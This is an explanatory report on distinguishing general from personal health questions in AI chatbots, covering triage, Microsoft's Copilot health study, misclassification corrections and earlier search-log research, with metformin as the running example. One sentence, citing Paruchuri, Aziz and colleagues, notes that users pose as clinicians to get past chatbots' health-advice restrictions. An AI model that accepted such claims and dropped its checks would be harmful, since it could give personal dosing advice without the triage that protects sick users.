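# Telling general health questions from personal medical ones in AI chatbots, and directing people to care

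## What makes a health question personal

Many people put health questions to AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. Some want to know what a disease is, how a test works or what a medicine does. Others describe a rash, a blood result or a list of tablets and ask what it means for them. Someone curious about a medicine needs an explanation, but someone who feels ill after taking it may need questions about their symptoms, a warning, or advice to see a doctor that day. Librarians and telephone nurses dealt with this difference long before chatbots existed.

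### General, personal and ambiguous questions

A *general health question* is about a condition, test or treatment, and its answer does not depend on any one person's circumstances. An example is "What does the appendix do?" A *personal medical query* is one whose right answer depends on the health of a particular person, either the user or someone the user cares for. For example, "Is this dose too high for my father?" cannot be answered without knowing the father's age, kidney function and other medicines. Facts like these, which change the right answer, make up the *patient context*.

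An *ambiguous question* is worded in general terms but may have a personal concern behind it. "What are the side effects of metformin?" could come from a nursing student revising for an exam or from a man who took his first tablet this morning and feels sick.

These definitions cover parts of a spectrum, and real messages fall all along it. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) puts "what does high cholesterol mean" at one end and a user who describes persistent headaches and lists their medications at the other. A conversation can also move along the spectrum, as when a user starts with a general question and mentions a symptom three messages later.

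Some health questions are general. What the appendix does, for example, has the same answer for everybody. But the answers to many questions that look simple depend on the person's circumstances. The University of Texas at El Paso Library's *Policy Regarding Medical Research Assistance* goes too far by extending this to every question: "There are no simple health questions. Each question exists within a factual circumstance."

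### Four things that come apart

How personal a health question is depends on whose health it concerns, what the user has disclosed, whether a decision depends on the answer, and how urgent the matter could be. These factors often occur together, but finding one doesn't establish the others. The usual shortcut of looking for the word "I" works badly.

A user who asks "My blood group is O positive. What does 'positive' mean?" has mentioned himself and disclosed a medical fact. His question is still general under the definitions above, because the answer is the same for everyone and he will probably not act on it. A mother's question about her baby's fever is fully personal, even if she never mentions herself.

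The question "What is the maximum daily dose of metformin?" doesn't mention anyone, but the answer depends on how well the person's kidneys work. *Glucophage 500 mg film coated tablets*, the information for professionals on one brand of the drug in emc, the UK's electronic medicines compendium, gives a maximum of 3 g a day for an adult with healthy kidneys. The maximum is 1 g for someone whose kidneys filter only 30 to 44 millilitres of blood a minute, compared with 90 or more in health, and nobody below 30 should take the drug. A reader with failing kidneys who sees the accurate figure of 3 g and decides to double up on tablets is about to do something dangerous. A chatbot can't detect this risk from the wording of the question, because a user who doesn't mention her kidneys may still have kidney disease.

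Whether a health question involves a decision is also separate from how urgent it is. Someone who asks "Should I take my tablet before breakfast or after?" has a real choice to make, but very little depends on it. Another user might ask which soups are gentle on the stomach and mention in passing that she is breathing fast and cannot keep water down. Those symptoms are urgent even though she only asked about food.

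### One medicine, five messages

Metformin is a common treatment for type 2 diabetes, a condition in which the body makes too little insulin or the insulin it makes does not work properly. The drug lowers the level of sugar in the blood. Here are five messages about it, in order from general to urgent:

1. How does metformin work?
2. What are the side effects of metformin?
3. Is diarrhoea common on metformin?
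4. I started metformin and have diarrhoea.
5. I take metformin, have been vomiting for two days and am breathing fast.

How metformin works is a general health question. The answer needs only to be correct and clear, and the chatbot does not need to ask the user questions or advise them to seek care. The drug reduces how much glucose the liver makes, helps the body's tissues take glucose out of the blood, and changes how the gut handles it. It does not make the body release more insulin, so it does not cause low blood sugar when taken alone, according to the emc information for professionals.

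The question about side effects is ambiguous. The NHS's *Metformin* page, last reviewed in August 2026, lists nausea, vomiting, diarrhoea, stomach pain, loss of appetite, a changed sense of taste and vitamin B12 deficiency as common effects. Most of these should ease after a couple of weeks. A good answer gives that list and then the serious effects, above all lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that affects fewer than one user in 10,000. It also describes the signs of this condition and what to do about them, because the man with his first tablet may need that information and the answer is no less useful to the nursing student.

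If someone asks whether diarrhoea is common with metformin, the answer is yes, and it should include figures. UK documents class it as "very common", meaning that it affects at least one person in ten, but the true figure could be much higher. *Metformin Hydrochloride tablets, for oral use*, a US drug label from Cardinal Health, summarises an American trial in which 53% of 141 patients on metformin had diarrhoea, compared with 12% of 145 on placebo. Six per cent of the metformin patients stopped taking the drug because of it. Doses in the trial went up to 2,550 mg a day, and the label warns that trial rates may not match those in practice, so "between one in ten and one in two" is about as precise as the answer can be. The question still mentions no patient, but a person who picks one symptom out of a list may well have it, so the answer should also cover when diarrhoea usually starts and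 what to do if it does not pass.

"I started metformin and have diarrhoea" is a personal medical query because the right answer depends on when the user began the tablets, how bad the diarrhoea is, whether they are drinking enough, how well their kidneys work and what else they take. A *clarifying question*, one the chatbot asks the user to get missing patient context, would help here. If the diarrhoea is mild and the tablets are new, it is probably the stomach upset that is common in the first weeks. emc's patient leaflet *Metformin 500 mg film-coated tablets* recommends spreading the doses over the day and taking them with or straight after a meal. The NHS advises anyone whose side effects are bothersome or persistent to speak to a pharmacist or doctor. Severe diarrhoea is more serious because it dehydrates the body, and in that case the leaflet advises stopping metformin for a short time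 and talking to a doctor.

The official sources differ slightly on whether she should take her next tablet. The NHS advises people to keep taking the medicine unless someone advises them to stop. The leaflet's advice is that a patient whose stomach symptoms continue should stop and then talk to the doctor. Either way she would speak to a professional, so a chatbot does better to send her to one with the question than to choose between the two sources.

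The last message describes a possible emergency. Two days of vomiting can cause dehydration, which can impair the kidneys. Because the kidneys clear metformin from the body, the drug can then build up. Metformin reduces the liver's uptake of lactate, according to the Cardinal Health label, and lactate then accumulates in the blood. Vomiting and trouble breathing are signs of the resulting acidosis. They also fit diabetic ketoacidosis, in which the body starts to run out of insulin and harmful substances called ketones build up. NHS 111 Wales' *Diabetic ketoacidosis* lists deep or fast breathing as a sign and notes that the condition sometimes affects people with type 2 diabetes.

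A chatbot cannot tell these two conditions apart, but it does not need to, because either can be fatal. The NHS tells people to call 999, the British emergency number, for suspected lactic acidosis, and the patient leaflet says to stop taking metformin. This advice belongs in the first line of the answer, before any explanation of how lactate accumulates.

### Triage, and the ways to get it wrong

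*Triage* is deciding how urgently a person needs care and where they should get it. *Under-triage* means advising less urgent care than the case needs, such as telling the user who is breathing fast to book an appointment for next week. *Over-triage* means advising more urgent care than needed, which leaves people spending a night in a waiting room and takes up hospital staff's time.

Official documents can over-triage too. The patient leaflet on emc lists stomach upsets, which affect more than one user in ten, with lactic acidosis under a heading about stopping the tablets and immediately contacting a doctor or the nearest hospital. Milder advice appears only in the text below. Someone who followed the heading alone might go to hospital with a symptom that usually goes away by itself.

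A *referral* is advice to seek professional care that specifies whom to see and how soon, such as "Ask your pharmacist about this tomorrow if it hasn't eased." A *disclaimer* is a standard statement that the chatbot is not a doctor or that its answer is not medical advice. The two often appear together at the end of an answer, and people confuse them. But a disclaimer doesn't specify whom to see or how soon, so it doesn't help a person with a possible emergency get care.

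A chatbot has to treat a message as being about a patient before it can triage. Some systems use an *intent classifier* for this, which is software that assigns a message or conversation to a category according to what the user wants. When the text is ambiguous, the classifier assigns a *default label*. It can treat a personal medical query as a general question, which is a *missed personal query*, or false negative, or treat a general question as personal, which is a *false alarm*, or false positive. A false alarm irritates a nursing student who has to explain that she does not have diabetes or take any tablets. A missed query can leave a sick person without follow-up questions or a referral. Even a chatbot that recognises that a patient is describing her own symptoms may send her to the wrong place.

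The boundary between general and personal questions matters because an accurate general answer can leave a person unaware that they need care. Suppose the man who has been vomiting for two days types only "Is vomiting a side effect of metformin?" A correct general answer is that vomiting is a common side effect and usually passes within a couple of weeks. After reading that, he may well stay at home. But the NHS page lists vomiting both as a common side effect and as a symptom of lactic acidosis, and only the details of his case (two days of vomiting, fast breathing) show which passage applies to him. He may not see the danger himself, because according to the US label lactic acidosis often begins subtly, with symptoms that have many possible causes.

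### How librarians and telephone nurses drew the line

Librarians have long answered strangers' health questions without being clinicians, by limiting what staff do with any question, whoever asks it. The *Health and Medical Reference Guidelines* (2015) from RUSA, a division of the American Library Association, bar staff from interpreting or recommending anything about diagnoses or treatments. Staff should make their role clear, interview users discreetly about what they are looking for, and avoid assumptions about how they will use the material. Handouts should carry a disclaimer. Health Education England's *Dealing with enquiries*, written for health service libraries, summarizes the rule as "information not advice". Staff explain that they cannot advise on an individual case, and offer material that enquirers can take to their own clinicians.

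Librarians disagree about how much to explain. Staff at El Paso refer users to a dictionary instead of explaining unfamiliar medical terms. The American guidance in *The Consumer Health Reference Interview and Ethical Issues* advises librarians not to withhold information, even when the disease is usually fatal, but to stress that every situation is different and that the person should discuss it with a health care provider.

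The rule means librarians don't have to guess who is ill, but it works poorly when someone is in danger. The RUSA guidelines contain no instructions for when a user describes an emergency at the desk, and their referrals are to other sources of information.

Telephone nurses assume the opposite, that there is a patient. Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content's *Office-Hours Telehealth Triage Protocols User’s Guide* (2026) sets out the method for American nurses, who mostly have to follow standard protocols because the law treats advice to callers as medical practice. The nurse's main task is to assign the patient to one of nine levels, from "call 911 now" through "see in office today" to home care. She aims to learn the most serious symptom within a minute. She asks about the most dangerous possibilities first and works down to the least dangerous, and every protocol includes prompts about how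 severe the symptom is and how long it has lasted. In a suspected emergency, she triages the patient and gives first aid instructions before taking the caller's details. Patients who must go in immediately get very little other advice, perhaps only on first aid or pain control.

NHS Direct, a nurse-led line that opened in 1998 and later gave way to NHS 111, took calls from people with general health questions and from people with symptoms. A health advisor first prioritised every call and sent emergencies straight to 999. The remaining callers either received health information or went on to a nurse for assessment. *A study of urgent and emergency referrals from NHS Direct within England* (Cook, Randhawa and colleagues, 2015) analysed about 1.39 million calls from four months of 2010 and 2011. About 11.5% ended in health information and 27.9% in advice on self-care, while 19% led to an ambulance,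 an emergency department or an urgent appointment with a family doctor. The data covered calls about symptoms, so the 11.5% is a poor guide to how many people rang out of general interest. It does suggest that some people with symptoms need only information.

American poison centers make this distinction in their records, logging a call as an "exposure" when somebody has come into contact with a substance and as an "information call" when the caller only has a question. National Capital Poison Center's *National poison center statistics, 2024* reports 2,092,689 human exposures and 285,736 information calls, a ratio of more than seven to one, so the person answering can reasonably begin by assuming that someone has been exposed. A chatbot cannot make the same assumption, because people also ask it health questions for homework or out of curiosity.

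## How many health questions to chatbots are personal

In the main study of this question, Costa-Gomes and colleagues at Microsoft sorted more than 500,000 health conversations that people had with Copilot in January 2026. They classified about 41% as general health information and about 19% as questions about symptoms or conditions. The share of personal medical questions is probably higher than 19%, because their classifier counted ambiguous questions as general.

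### How Microsoft sorted the conversations

*Nature Health* published the study by Costa-Gomes and colleagues in April 2026, a month after the preprint. The researchers all worked at Microsoft AI. They sampled only consumer Copilot conversations, excluding company and school accounts. About 22% of the conversations came from the United States, and about 45% were in English.

Software first removed names, phone numbers, addresses, passport and social security numbers, and bank details. A large language model, the type of AI that chatbots run on, then wrote a short English summary of each conversation's subject and the user's aim, without the user's words. All later analysis used these summaries, and according to the preprint, no researcher saw the raw text.

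The same system gave each conversation one general topic, and the half-million are a random sample of those under "Health and Fitness". The list of topics comes from *It's About Time*, an earlier study of Copilot by Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025), which puts mental health under a different heading, "Personal Growth and Wellness". Sampling from "Health and Fitness" alone therefore probably excluded many conversations about anxiety or depression, as well as very short or vague exchanges, which get no topic.

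A second classifier then gave each health conversation one of twelve intents from a list that Microsoft's clinician scientists wrote beforehand. It also recorded whose health the conversation was about and any symptom or condition the user explicitly mentioned. The published percentages leave out two of the twelve categories, which are only for conversations that don't fit the other ten.

To find the subjects inside each category, the researchers gave a language model batches of summaries and told it to group them by what the user was trying to do. The model named the groups, and the researchers ranked them by size. These groups are looser than the twelve categories because no clinician defined them in advance.

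The intent classifier's accuracy is hard to judge. The preprint reports that clinical scientists who independently labelled a sample of conversations agreed with the classifier, but it gives no figure. The sample could also include only conversations that were open to human review, which may differ from the rest.

### What people asked about

The shares in the preprint's chart add up to 100%, apart from rounding:

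| Category | What it covers | Share of health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Health information and education | How a medicine works, what causes a condition, general nutrition | 40.7% |
| Research and academic support | Literature reviews, exam preparation | 11.6% |
| Symptom questions and health concerns | Symptoms, worries, test results | 10.9% |
| Medical paperwork | Forms, letters, notes | 9.8% |
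| Fitness, lifestyle and coaching | Diet, exercise, sleep, habits | 9.0% |
| Condition information and care questions | Conditions, medicines, ongoing care | 8.0% |
| Emotional wellbeing | Coping, stress | 3.9% |
| Healthcare navigation | Finding care, appointments | 3.1% |
| Insurance, coverage and benefits | Bills, claims, costs | 2.7% |
| Digital tools and fitness apps | Setting up devices, reading their data | 0.4% |

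Symptom and condition questions add up to 18.9%, the "nearly one in five" that Microsoft quotes as the personal share. But these two categories do not correspond exactly to personal questions. One of the larger groups of condition questions, 12.2% of them, is about how conditions develop and change over time, and some of those could well be general.

At a guess, there are more personal queries outside the two categories than general ones inside them. In the largest group under fitness (26.6%), users want tailored meal plans, calorie targets and nutrition advice, and a calorie target that suits one person is dangerous for another who has an eating disorder. The largest group under emotional wellbeing (30.5%) is about users' own emotional or behavioural difficulties. Counting every fitness and wellbeing conversation as personal would raise the personal share to 31.8%, even with no ambiguous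 questions reclassified.

In the general category, the largest group of questions (18.8%) is about how specific treatments, medicines or procedures work. Next come the causes, symptoms and risk factors of diseases (11.9%), then healthy eating, supplements and food safety (9.7%), anatomy and biology in plain language (8.0%), and everyday prevention and self-care (6.5%). The first two groups make up 30.7% of the category, and 45% of it lies in smaller groups that the preprint does not list, so "dominated" is too strong a word for Costa-Gomes and colleagues to use of questions about specific treatments and conditions. They take the prominence of these questions as a sign that many users are working towards a decision of their own, but students ask about specific drugs too.

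Questions about medicines fall into three categories. Questions about how they work are general information, questions about their safety, side effects and interactions make up 6.8% of the symptom category, and "questions about medications, supplements, and treatments" are the largest group in the condition category. A question about metformin could fall into any of these categories, depending on a few words of context.

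### Asking for someone else

About 80% of the conversations in the symptom and condition categories concerned the user's own health. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that roughly one in seven was on behalf of someone else, such as a child, an ageing parent or a partner. These made up nearly 3% of all health conversations. For emotional wellbeing, 72% of users asked about themselves and about 15% about someone else. In 13% of cases, the classifier could not identify whom the conversation was about.

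The researchers point out that details may be less accurate or complete when they come from a relative. A mother can see her baby's rash but can't feel what it feels like, and a son may not know all the tablets his father takes. A chatbot that assumes the person typing is the patient will also get the patient's age wrong, and perhaps the dose.

The people who ask for others are often women. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) studied 15,555 health conversations from ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who had donated their full chat histories and given their gender. In Nigeria, 11% of women's health conversations were about a dependent, compared with 1% of men's. The figures were 9% and 4% in Pakistan, 6% and 1% in Brazil, and 3% for both in India. These percentages cover all health conversations, including those about fitness and general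 information, so they are not comparable with Microsoft's one in seven.

### Phones, desktops and the time of day

People ask more personal things on their phones. Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah report in *Health Check*, Microsoft's own summary of the study, that phone users asked about symptoms and conditions at twice the rate of desktop users. Conversations about emotional wellbeing were 75% more common on phones, while research and academic work was three times as common on desktops.

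Costa-Gomes and colleagues suggest that the device could guide how Copilot prioritises and presents its answers, but it is a weak clue to what any one user wants. If 18.9% of all health conversations are about symptoms or conditions, and the phone rate is double the desktop rate, then the phone rate must be below 38%, however the traffic divides between the two, so most health conversations on phones are about something else.

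The mix also changes over the day. Emotional wellbeing makes up 3.4% of health conversations in the morning and daytime, 4.3% in the evening and 5.2% at night, according to Tolmachev and colleagues. Symptom questions also make up a larger share at night.

Emotional wellbeing can make up a larger share of conversations at night without more people asking about it, because students and office workers stop asking about essays and forms in the late evening. This can explain only part of the change. Academic work and paperwork make up about 21% of conversations across the whole day. If both stopped at night and nothing else changed, emotional wellbeing would go from 3.4% to about 4.3%, or slightly more if academic work and paperwork have an above-average share during the day. Since it reaches 5.2%, people must also be asking about emotional subjects more often relative to the other things they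 ask about.

Why they do so is less clear. The researchers stress that clinics are shut at those hours, and add that people may have more time to think about themselves in the evening. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) also mentions closed clinics, and puts seven in ten of ChatGPT's healthcare conversations outside normal clinic hours. But a clinic open from nine to five on weekdays is closed for 76% of the week, and for about 64% of the waking hours of someone who sleeps eight hours a night. Seven in ten is therefore close to what one would expect if people asked about their health evenly across their waking hours.

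### The default label and the lower bound

The preprint's example of an ambiguous question is "What are the side effects of metformin?" When nothing else in the conversation shows whether the user takes the drug, the classifier labels the question general. This default is reasonable for counting because it keeps guesses out of the personal categories. The same rule would be a more serious matter in a live chatbot, because it would also affect the answer.

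The rule pushes the errors in one direction. Personal queries slip into the general category whenever the user leaves out the context, and Costa-Gomes and colleagues therefore say that their personal share may be a lower bound. They do not estimate how far above it the true figure lies, but the range is easy to work out. If *f* is the fraction of the general category that is really personal, then

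personal share = 18.9% + *f* × 40.7%

| Fraction of the general category that is personal | Personal share of all health conversations | Fraction of personal queries that the classifier caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9% | 100% |
| 10% | 23% | 82% |
| 25% | 29% | 65% |
| 50% | 39% | 48% |
| All | 60% | 32% |

The last column assumes that the classifier never made the opposite mistake. If *f* is 25%, the personal share is 1.5 times the published one, and the classifier missed about a third of the personal queries. Once *f* passes 27%, personal queries outnumber general questions. They would make up half of all health conversations only if *f* reached 76%, which seems unlikely for a category that includes plain explanations of anatomy.

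Small changes in *f* involve many people. Tolmachev and colleagues write that Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and Copilot together handle over 50 million health questions a day. If those questions split between general and personal as the Copilot conversations did, which the study did not test, the difference between 19% and 29% would be about five million personal questions a day.

### Correcting for both kinds of error

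The table allows for missed personal queries but not for false alarms. Epidemiologists have a standard correction for both, which they use when an imperfect test measures how common a disease is. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It requires the classifier's *sensitivity*, the fraction of truly personal queries that it labels personal, and its *specificity*, the fraction of all other conversations that it labels as something else.

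The conversations with a personal label are the personal queries that the classifier caught plus the false alarms:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose, using invented error rates, that the classifier catches 60% of personal queries and correctly labels 98% of the rest. The observed share of personal queries is 18.9%, so the true share would be (0.189 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.169 / 0.58, or about 29%.

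If the sensitivity stays at 60% but the specificity falls to 90%, the true share is 0.089 / 0.50, or about 18%, which is below the observed 18.9%. The classifier still misses 40% of personal queries, but false alarms slightly outnumber the misses because far more conversations are non-personal. So 18.9% is a lower bound only as long as missed queries outnumber false alarms. The default label makes that likely, since the classifier needs some positive reason to call a conversation personal, but only checking the labels could prove it.

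Specificity cannot be below about 81%, because there would then be more false alarms than personal labels, and the formula would return a negative share. The formula also fails when the classifier applies the personal label to general and personal questions at the same rate, because the labels then contain no information about which questions are personal.

The error rates have to come from a sample that people have checked, and a small sample makes the corrected figure imprecise. Edwards and colleagues describe a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's errors lowers that to 2.4%. But the study that measured the test's accuracy included only 32 people without HIV, and the standard error on the corrected figure is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the figure itself. The error rates from the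 checked sample must also hold in the main sample. Costa-Gomes and colleagues do not report a sensitivity or a specificity in their preprint, so readers can try plausible values but cannot calculate the true share.

### What another classifier got wrong

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella come closest to filling the gap, since they applied Microsoft's twelve categories to the ChatGPT conversations they studied and did publish a figure. One of them labelled 100 messages, 25 from each country, without seeing the classifier's labels. The researcher and the classifier agreed on 82% of the messages. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two labellers always agree, was 0.78.

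Most disagreements were between neighbouring categories. In the most common kind, the classifier chose general information where the human chose something more specific, as one would expect from Microsoft's default label. The disagreements also give a rough upper limit on *f*. About 35 of the 100 messages must have had the general label, given how common it was in each country. If all 18 disagreements were general labels that should have been personal ones, about half of the general labels were wrong. The real fraction must be lower, because some disagreements were of other kinds.

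That ceiling comes from a different classifier used on a different chatbot, and 100 messages is a small test. Agreement was lowest in Nigeria, at 17 of 25 messages, and the general category was also largest there, at 49% of health conversations. A classifier that overused the general label in Nigeria would explain both results, but they could also be due to chance.

A larger check would still miss personal concerns that users leave out, because the human labeller, like the classifier, saw only the conversation. If a man who has just started metformin asks about its side effects and mentions nothing else, both will wrongly label his question general. Their agreement therefore measures how well the classifier interprets what users write, but not how often it misses concerns they don't mention.

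### Did the summaries lose personal details?

Symptom and condition questions together made up 27% to 33% of the ChatGPT health conversations, depending on the country. Microsoft's figure for the same two categories was 18.9%. One possible reason for the difference is that the ChatGPT classifier used the full text of the messages, while Microsoft's used summaries.

Neither study tested this, so what follows is an inference. A user might write "what are the side effects of metformin, I've felt sick since Tuesday". If the summary left out the sickness and read "the user asks about the side effects of metformin", the default label would classify a personal medical query as a general question. Personal details could also be lost in translation. More than half of the conversations were in languages other than English, and in some languages a speaker can complain of a headache without any word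 for "my", so the translated summary has to add the word or leave it out.

The summaries did keep some personal facts. In the symptom and condition categories, the classifier could link about 95% of conversations to the user or a dependent. But this figure covers only conversations whose summaries kept the personal detail. Any that lost it would be in the general category and so would not be counted. A summary can also make a general question look personal, if the model writing it describes a user who only asked about a drug as taking it.

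Other differences could also explain the gap between 19% and about 30%. The ChatGPT users were crowdworkers in four countries who were paid for their chat histories, and their conversations ran from December 2022 to February 2026. Microsoft's conversations all came from January, when New Year's resolutions may have increased the number of questions about fitness. The simplest way to test the effect of using summaries would be to run one classifier on both the full text and the summaries of the same donated conversations, and count how many labels change.

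### What people say when a pollster asks

Surveys can ask people about motives they left out of their chats. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. Of all adults surveyed, 34% said they use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults surveyed said they use them to figure out what is causing symptoms, 22% to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis, and 20% to help understand lab results.

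Roughly three in four people who use chatbots for health use them for symptoms, but symptom questions make up only 11% of Copilot's health conversations. Both figures can be right because Pew counted people and Microsoft counted conversations. The questionnaire that Pew Research Center (2026) published begins "Do you ever use", so a single occasion is enough for a yes. If a woman had twenty health conversations with a chatbot last year, two of them about symptoms, Pew would count her as someone who uses chatbots for symptoms, while a log like Microsoft's would have only two of her twenty conversations in the symptom category.

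The two methods also treat ambiguous questions differently. A man just diagnosed with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, might ask a chatbot "what is atrial fibrillation". Copilot's classifier would file that under general information, but he would tell Pew that he uses chatbots to learn more about a diagnosis, as 42% of chatbot users do. Pew's figures are not enough to estimate *f*, because they do not include how often people ask or how they word their questions, but they make a value near zero hard to believe.

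Some users have a reason to leave personal details out of their questions. Of those who use chatbots for health, 29% told Pew that they would be extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with one, 42% somewhat comfortable, and 26% not too comfortable or not at all. A person in the last group who feels ill on metformin may well ask only a general question about its side effects. But in a February and March 2026 survey by KFF, an American health policy organisation, 41% of people who use AI for health information had uploaded test results, doctors' notes or similar records.

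Pew's survey also has limits, starting with its reliance on what people remember and are willing to admit. It covers only Americans, who account for about a fifth of the Copilot conversations. Its questions don't separate respondents' own symptoms from those of a child or parent, so they can't be used to check Microsoft's figure of one in seven. The margin of error for the full sample is 1.8 percentage points, but Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) gives a cumulative response rate of 3%, which accounts for everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it. Pew aims to make its panel representative of US adults, but people who keep answering surveys could still use chatbots differently from other adults.

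Fifteen per cent of US adults told Pew that they use chatbots to help decide whether to go to a doctor. Copilot's logs very likely include many conversations of that sort, but they record only the conversations, so Costa-Gomes and colleagues could not tell whether people went on to seek care, how they understood the answers, or whether they made better decisions as a result. In Pew's survey, 95% of those who use chatbots for health called the information at least somewhat helpful, though someone whose chatbot had wrongly told them to stay at home might have said the same.

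## How software tells the two kinds apart

Suppose a user types "started metformin last week, the runs since tuesday, normal?" Anyone reading this will assume that the user takes metformin and has diarrhoea. Software has to infer both from a message that doesn't contain the word "I" or "diarrhoea".

### From message to label

Designers first decide how much text the classifier receives. It may get only the latest message, that message and a few earlier ones, the whole conversation, or a summary, as in the Copilot study. The app can also send the classifier the type of device and the time of day.

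The software then uses one of three main methods. A *keyword rule* checks the text for set phrases, such as "I have" followed by the name of a disease, and would miss the metformin message. A *trained classifier* learns from messages that people have labelled. It turns each message into numbers, such as a count of each word, and learns how strongly each number points to a personal query. It then calculates a score between 0 and 1 for each new message. A *prompted language model* receives written definitions of the categories, usually with a few examples, followed by the message, and generates the name of a category. It doesn't need to be trained on labelled messages for this task.

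Finally, the system turns the output into a label. If a trained classifier gives the metformin message a score of 0.8, the message counts as personal when the threshold is 0.5 but not when it is 0.9. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more missed personal queries.

Designers who use a prompted model restrict its output instead. The prompt for *MedPT* (2025), a dataset of medical questions in Brazilian Portuguese, allows exactly one of seven types per question, such as "Diagnosis" or "Treatment", with "Others" for questions the model cannot classify confidently. None of the seven types separates general questions from personal ones, so "How does metformin work?" and the message about the runs could both be labeled "Treatment".

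### Signals, and how they mislead

Several features of a message suggest that it is about a real patient. But each also appears in messages that aren't about a patient, or that are about a different person than they seem to be.

| Signal | Typical personal query | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| First-person wording | "I have diabetes, can I fast?" | "My textbook says metformin can cause acidosis. How?" |
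| Mention of another person | "Is this too much for my father?" | "Asking for a friend: can you drink on metformin?", from a man who takes it himself |
| Symptom with duration or severity | "Vomiting for two days, getting worse" | A student's case study: "A 54-year-old woman has been vomiting for two days" |
| Test value | "My fasting sugar was 9 today" | "Why is a fasting sugar of 7 the cut-off for diabetes?" |
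| Named medicine and dose | "On metformin 500 mg twice a day" | A trainee pharmacist practising labels for the same tablets |
| Earlier turns | A question about doses after the user has mentioned kidney disease | The same user, now helping her daughter with biology homework |
| Device or time of day | A phone at two in the morning | A nurse on a night shift looking something up |

In *Search and Breast Cancer*, Paul, White and Horvitz (2016) used further signals from web searches. Someone who types "oncologist" may only want to know what the word means, but "oncologist in seattle" suggests that they plan to see one. An age, as in "breast cancer at age 55", also suggests that the search is personal. The name of a breast cancer drug such as tamoxifen is better evidence of this than the word "hospital", which people search for all sorts of reasons. Technical terms suggest that the searcher is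 not a patient, because nurses, doctors and students use terms that patients rarely do. So do searches for many different diseases, which often come from professionals or from anxious people exploring.

The student's case study is probably the hardest of these to distinguish from a real personal question. It includes an age, a symptom, a duration, a medicine and a dose, while real patients often leave out half of these details. Software that relies on these signals alone can therefore rate a case study as more likely to be personal than a real patient's question.

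Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) note in *What's Up, Doc?* that people sometimes pose as clinicians to get past a chatbot's restrictions on health advice. A classifier that relies on this claim will label a personal medical query as professional work.

### Earlier work on search logs and tweets

Researchers were trying to separate patients from curious readers years before chatbots became popular. Cartright, White and Horvitz (2011), in *Intentions and Attention in Exploratory Health Search*, compared web searches that aimed to diagnose an illness from symptoms with more general health searches. Later researchers mostly wanted to find anonymous search engine users who had a particular disease, so they could study those users' earlier searches.

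The easiest way to find personal medical questions is to look for users who say that they are ill. Yom-Tov, Borsa and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Identification of Web-Based Risk Markers for Health Events*, searched six months of American Bing queries for the name of a condition combined with a phrase such as "I have" or "living with". They found 18,859 users across 92 conditions. Yom-Tov (2018), in *Demographic differences in search engine use with implications for cohort selection*, described a similar rule that accepts "I have" or "been diagnosed with" before the name of a condition but rejects negations and questions that begin "Do I have". Rejecting those questions makes sense for a study that needs confirmed patients, but a chatbot should include them, because "Do I have diabetes?" is a personal medical query whether or not the user is ill.

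Rules of this kind pick out very few people. In *Detecting Devastating Diseases in Search Logs*, Paparrizos, White and Horvitz studied 479,787 people who had searched for pancreatic cancer. Only 3,203 of them (0.7%) had typed something like "just diagnosed with pancreatic cancer". Most of the others were presumably not patients, so 0.7% is not the share of patients that the rule caught. But in *Inferring individual attributes from search engine queries and auxiliary information*, Soldaini and Yom-Tov (2016) say that this approach is accurate about the people it finds but misses many other patients. To find more, they looked for users whose searches resembled those of the known patients, and preferred a selection whose distribution across American states matched the official disease figures.

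Yom-Tov found that women made 50% more of these statements than their share of the population would predict, and men 36% fewer. The statements averaged 13 words, compared with about three for an ordinary search, and women write more of the long queries. Men don't necessarily have fewer personal questions, though. *Classification of Health-Related Social Media Posts* found that male users of the health site WebMD asked for specific medical advice more often than female users did. If the same habits carry over to chatbots, a rule that looks for "I have" would miss more of men's personal queries than women's.

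Trained classifiers did better because they could combine weak signals. Yom-Tov and colleagues trained one on users who had stated their diagnosis in a search, to judge whether the disease a person searched for most was the one they had. It recognised 49.9% of the cases where the two matched and wrongly accepted 4.5% of the cases where they did not. Three counts worked as well as the full set of features: how often the user searched for the disease they searched for most, how often they searched for the second most, and how many diseases they looked up more than once. But everyone in the test had stated a diagnosis in a search, so the result may not hold for people who never do.

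Paul and colleagues relied on patterns in search histories rather than on such announcements. Three annotators, one of them medically trained, reviewed the histories of 480 people who had searched for "breast cancer" in at least three sessions. They looked for a sudden change of focus that suggested a new diagnosis, such as questions about biopsy results followed a few days later by questions about a specific stage of cancer. The patient could be the searcher or someone close to them. The classifier trained on these labels used both the wording and the timing of the searches.

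*Recall* is another name for sensitivity, and *precision* is the share of positive labels that are correct. The F1 score, their harmonic mean, was 76.5% for the trained classifier and about 54% for simple rules that counted revealing search terms. When Paul and colleagues raised the threshold until precision reached 90%, recall fell to about 40%. A chatbot tuned that way would rarely mistake a nursing student for a patient, but it would miss about three in five patients.

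The annotators agreed on only 69% to 77% of the histories, so even the "true" labels were uncertain. Paul and colleagues therefore also compared the results with official cancer statistics. The number of people in each state who searched for breast cancer had almost no correlation with the state's rate of the disease (0.04), while the number whom the classifier rated as probably diagnosed had a correlation of 0.35. This modest correlation suggests that the classifier was detecting some real cases.

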